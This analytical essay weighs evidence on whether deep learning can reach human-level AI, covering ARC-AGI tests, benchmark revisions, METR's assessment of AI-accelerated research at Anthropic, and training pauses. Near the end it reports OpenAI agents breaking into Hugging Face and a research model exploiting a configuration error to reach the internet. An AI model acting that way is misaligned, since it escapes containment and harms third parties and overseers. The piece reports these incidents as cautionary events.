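Critics often reply to a high score by saying that passing a test is not the same as having the ability, and they have a good argument. Exams work for people because people tend to misunderstand things in similar ways, and examiners know which questions will reveal those misunderstandings. A machine may misunderstand in ways that no person would, and the same questions may not reveal this. Beger and colleagues borrow the phrase "Potemkin understanding" for passing a test without the understanding it is meant to show. The phrase refers to the painted villages that supposedly hid the poverty of the Russian countryside.

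They tested the idea on ARC-AGI-1. Someone who has understood a rule should be able to do more than produce one correct grid, so the researchers gave models five other jobs for each task:

- Write a program that carries out the rule.
- Judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it.
- Invent a new pair that follows it.
- Repair a pair that breaks it.
- Start from an output grid and find an input that would produce it.

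Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63% to 89% of the ordinary tasks. They did all five jobs correctly on only 21% to 58% of those tasks, and on 1% to 8% of the 50 new tasks written for the study.

Part of the drop comes from multiplying probabilities. A model with an 85% chance of doing each job correctly would do all five only 44% of the time (0.85⁵) if its failures were unrelated. It is more telling that models often contradicted their own rule after writing a correct program for it. Even here the comparison with people is not quite fair, because the models did each job with no memory of the others.

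The low scores on the new tasks may mean that the models had seen the older ones in training, or that the new ones are harder. Nobody tested ordinary people on all five jobs. The researchers kept a new task if at least one of two or three team members could solve it in the usual way. Most of the models also ran with little reasoning, and Astra was not among them. The study is good evidence that a model can produce a correct grid without firmly grasping the rule, but weaker evidence of how far models fall short of people.

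*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examines whether o3 reached its answers through the intended ideas or through accidental regularities in the examples. The difference matters in itself to anyone who wants to understand intelligence. It also matters to people who only want useful work, because shortcuts tend to fail when conditions change. This practical reason for doubt gradually disappears if a model keeps succeeding as conditions change.

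### Which claims survive

On this evidence, most of the strong claims have failed or lack a good test, while the weaker ones have lasted better.

| Alleged gap | Refuted | Standing | Untested by these results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few examples | Language models can't infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples | They need far more earlier training than people | Whether practice on similar tasks explains their success |
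| Causes | Deep networks can't build and use a causal model | None of the stronger claims | Causal reasoning from messy records, without experiments |
| Reliable reasoning | Deep networks can't do long, difficult reasoning | They make errors that users can't predict, especially without a checker | Freshly altered versions of familiar puzzles |
| The physical world | Nothing | Text leaves out much that children experience | Whether language models can guide a robot through an unfamiliar home |
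| Continual learning | Models can't learn anything new while working | Most do not change their weights as a result | Whether notes can replace such changes over months |

The entries under "refuted" concern whole systems, which include notes, reasoning and sometimes outside tools. A critic can defend more of the old claims by applying them only to a bare network that predicts text, but almost nobody now proposes to build human-level AI from such a network alone.

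### Do the tests keep changing?

Supporters of deep learning complain that whenever a model passes a test, critics replace it with a harder one and say the old test never measured intelligence. The ARC series can look like an example. Its first version lasted five years, the second about one, and the third less than six months. ARC Prize is already considering tests of open-ended invention and of AI that improves itself.

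The Foundation describes its target, the gap between AI and people, as "definitionally a moving target". Changing the test as AI improves is sensible if the aim is to find out what gaps remain. ARC Prize also said when it launched ARC-AGI-3, before Astra's success, that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop repeated the point in September, writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

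The complaint is fair when a critic changes the test but keeps the old conclusion. Someone who said that language models would never solve unfamiliar puzzles, and now says that puzzles were never important, should first admit being wrong about the puzzles. The new objection may be good, but the failed prediction is a reason to trust that critic's next prediction of this kind a little less.

Developers also change the scores they publish. *Fortune* compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication, according to The Next Web. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score listed for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Not every change favoured OpenAI, and the company said that such tests normally vary by a few percentage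 points. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspect "benchmaxxing", which means running a test under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI thinks the changes may be ordinary last-minute confusion, and suggests that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published score.

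## If something is missing, how long might it take to find?

If deep learning needs a new idea to reach human-level AI, such as a way for models to keep learning on the job, then the stage view is right, but human-level AI could still be two or forty years away. Someone might find the idea next month, or might have published it already, since back-propagation and convolution were both in print for decades before AlexNet made them famous.

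The wait depends on how many ideas are missing and on whether researchers can look for them at the same time. Suppose three ideas are missing and each takes five years to find on average, with the same chance of success every month. If nobody can start on one idea until someone has found the one before, the search takes 15 years on average. If researchers look for all three at once, the average is about 9 years: about 1.7 years to find the first, another 2.5 to find the second, and another 5 to find the last. The gaps Hassabis listed (continual learning, memory and reasoning) look like problems that separate teams can work on at the same time, and one solution might cover two of them.

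### How long earlier ideas waited

| Idea | Later success | Delay | What researchers lacked in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (1958) | Back-propagation paper (1986) | 28 years | A practical way to train hidden layers, and people looking for one |
| Back-propagation (1986) | AlexNet (2012) | 26 years | Computing power and labelled pictures |
| Transformer (2017) | ChatGPT (2022) | 5 years | Larger models, and training on people's preferences |

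These delays had different causes, so they don't show that the wait is getting shorter. Only the 28 years after the perceptron were mainly a search for a missing idea, and for much of that time few people were searching. For the next 26 years, researchers had the idea but lacked the means to use it. By 2017, companies already had fast graphics processors and plenty of text from the web, and many more researchers were ready to try a new design as soon as someone published it.

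The delays also depend on what counts as success. Networks trained with back-propagation were reading cheques commercially by 1996, and counting that as success would cut back-propagation's delay to 10 years. Counting GPT-3 as a success would cut the transformer's delay to three years.

Even a long list of cases could mislead, because the recent ideas on it would be only those that succeeded quickly. Suppose that in every era, an idea is equally likely to take any whole number of years from 1 to 30 to succeed. All the ideas of 1958 would have succeeded by 1988, after 15.5 years on average. Of the ideas of 2017, only those that took nine years or less would have succeeded by 2026, after five years on average. The average delay would seem to have fallen by about two thirds, even though the true average was the same in both years.

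There is still good reason to think one of these delays, the wait for more computing power, won't repeat. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years between 1986 and 2012, it grew about 8,000-fold, and AI researchers could do little to speed that up. A new idea that runs on the computers companies already own would not have to wait for such growth. The larger number of researchers is a weaker reason for optimism. More people would not have found back-propagation sooner if they had all been writing symbolic programs, and today most of the money goes to refining language models.

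### People who expect more breakthroughs

Hassabis moved the late end of his estimate for AGI six years earlier in ten months. In December 2025 he thought it could be five to ten years away, or 2030 to 2035, according to Tom's Guide. By May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030 or sooner, and in October he said two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. He did not obviously lower his standard, since Mint describes his idea of AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. Tom's Guide attributes part of his confidence to progress with agents, systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Better agents are an advance, but they don't obviously solve continual learning.

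Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought the problems with agents, including their inability to keep learning, were solvable but difficult, and would take about that long to work through.

LeCun's forecasts are as much about his own research programme as about AGI. In October 2024 he said that getting every part of his proposed design to work would take years, if not a decade. In January 2025 he predicted that within three to five years nobody sensible would use language models as the central part of an AI system, a claim that can be checked between 2028 and 2030.

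Hassabis and Karpathy both name continual learning as a gap, but their dates are six or seven years apart. They disagree about how hard the problem is, and nobody has a good way to measure the difficulty of an unsolved problem. Karpathy's and LeCun's statements predate the systems of 2026, so either may have changed his mind.

### Handing the search to AI

These estimates could all be too late if AI systems find the missing ideas themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and choose the priorities. The claim sits awkwardly with OpenAI's October estimate that its agents finished fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, though an intern who gets help along the way can manage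 longer tasks than one who works alone. The company's next target is an AI researcher by March 2028 that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", in the words quoted by The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Zvi, extrapolates from the company's data that Claude will lead its research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

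With so little data, the answer depends heavily on the choice of curve. If the share rises by 25 percentage points every six months, it passes half in February 2027 and reaches 100% a year later. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, where the odds multiply by the same factor in each equal period. If the starting share was 1%, the odds rose 35-fold, from 1:99 to 26:74, and another such rise would put the share at 92% by February 2027. Both projections hold only if the remaining work is no harder to hand over than what Claude already leads. Choosing what to investigate may well be the last thing people hand over, and it matters most for finding a new idea.

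### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which led several forecasters to choose much earlier dates. METR spent 11 weeks examining benchmark scores, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, it found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

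METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Its tentative estimate is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but cannot explain why it lasted. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.)

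The size of the speed-up is much less certain than the headline figure suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If AI caused 80% of the extra progress, it would account for a speed-up of about 1.8 in the central case (1 + 0.8 × 1) but only 1.3 with other companies' models included (1 + 0.8 × 0.4).

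According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautions that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow start would make the later pace look more impressive.

Much also depends on models that outsiders cannot examine. Zvi, who accepts that progress has accelerated, grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it did not want to help other developers go faster. That reason is understandable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement.

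### Has Anthropic's pace doubled because of AI?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and automation of research plausibly explains the change.

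In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold, and in September it reported no sustained doubling. By early November, it wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed it.

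These positions are closer than they look. People can disagree about whether a doubling is "sustained", since a company can only confirm that some months after the doubling begins. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic gave when it released Haiku 5.5 because METR had scores for newer models than Anthropic's earlier estimates covered. The evidence for a substantial speed-up from AI is stronger than the evidence for any particular number.

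### Faster work and new methods

In informal polls, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, and even if the figure were accurate, it would not mean that the company moved 12 times as fast. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and half choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes only the coding 12 times as fast, the week's work takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of the original time. That is a speed-up of about 1.8 times, and even instant coding would only double the pace. Thomas Kwa of METR makes a related argument about Anthropic's code output, though he notes that some colleagues disagree.

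One reply to Kwa describes the same limit in product development. The team can now test ideas more easily, but "we find good ones about as often as before". If one idea in 100 works and a team has thousands waiting, testing ten times as many will produce ten times as many successes. If it has only 100 ideas worth testing, faster tests will only get it through the list sooner. Automated research is therefore most useful when researchers already know roughly where to look, as they usually do when tuning a known training method. They didn't have that guidance when back-propagation was invented in 1970, because most of the field had written off neural networks.

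Direct evidence on invention is scarce. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results. Two questions are a small sample, and the original authors may have favoured answers like their own. Still, the agents evidently fell short in something other than engineering.

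Anthropic's leaders do not claim that this has changed. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that current models could not yet create their successors without people, but might be able to soon.

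The best evidence on the other side comes from mathematics, where AI helped settle a problem that had defeated mathematicians for 87 years, according to Rodriguez. Solving it very likely took new ideas, but it is unclear how many came from the AI and how many from people. A program such as Lean can also check a finished proof with little computation, whereas the only way to find out whether a new learning method works in a very large model may be to train one. Suppose the current method makes errors on 10% of questions in a small model and 5% in a large one, while a new method makes errors on 14% and 2%. A system that ran a thousand experiments on small models would reject the new method every time, even though it works better in large ones.

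Hassabis has proposed a test of invention. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports a version in which an AI system with only the knowledge available in 1901 would have to reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905. In the version Kanchwala describes in *'It's Soon'*, the system starts from the knowledge of 1911 and must derive general relativity. Success at either would be impressive, but a failure would be hard to interpret because there may be too little text from before those dates to train a capable model. For a test closer to AI research, researchers could train a model only on material from before 2017 and see whether it came up with the transformer. They would have to avoid steering the model towards the answer they already know.

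### Could the speed-up feed itself?

If better AI speeds up research, it helps produce better AI, which speeds up research again. This feedback is self-sustaining only if each round brings at least as much improvement as the one before. Suppose a 10-point improvement on some index helps researchers gain another 8 points, those 8 bring another 6.4, and so on. The total then approaches 50 points. If each 10 points instead bring 11 more, the gains grow each round until something else stops them. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining.

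Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three steps. More capable models do more research work, that work adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models. METR's findings convinced him that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought. They changed his view less on whether progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power.

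His main doubt is about the middle step, because research also needs computers for experiments. A thousand tireless researchers sharing one computer would spend most of their time waiting for it. As Davidson says, a doubling of pace without an obvious shortage of computers rules out the strongest versions of this objection, but a shortage could still appear later. Progress could also slow if important methods only prove useful in models larger than any yet trained. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times during the assessment and isn't confident in its conclusion.

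AI may already be shortening the wait for a missing idea by helping people test possible ones, but there is much less evidence that it can come up with the idea itself.

### Pauses in training

In 2026, developers also began to slow their own work for safety reasons. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold after that, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It also said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In September, OpenAI paused training again when a research model used a configuration error to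 reach the internet. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Anthropic's delay is longer and did not follow an accident. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has put off pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of data, for its next model until at least January 2027. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Six weeks is substantial in the race between companies, but it is a small part of the difference between Hassabis's date and Karpathy's.

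Smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. These moves may slow the search for new ideas more than the postponed training run does, since many ideas can be tried in small models.

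Under a separate rule that applies directly to the feedback loop, Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, or roughly one every six weeks. If each model needed the last one's help from the first day, a 14-day wait would lengthen a 42-day cycle by a third, to 56 days, and a 90-day wait would more than triple it, to 132 days. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep using older models during the wait.

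A pause by one company also does little to change when someone first builds human-level AI if a rival is only a few months behind. Amodei wants federal law to make safety measures binding on every US developer. OpenAI's leaders have proposed flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Such limits could delay the most advanced systems by years if governments adopted and enforced them. But President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown. Amodei also puts US companies at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a limit that lasted longer than that would probably need China's agreement too.
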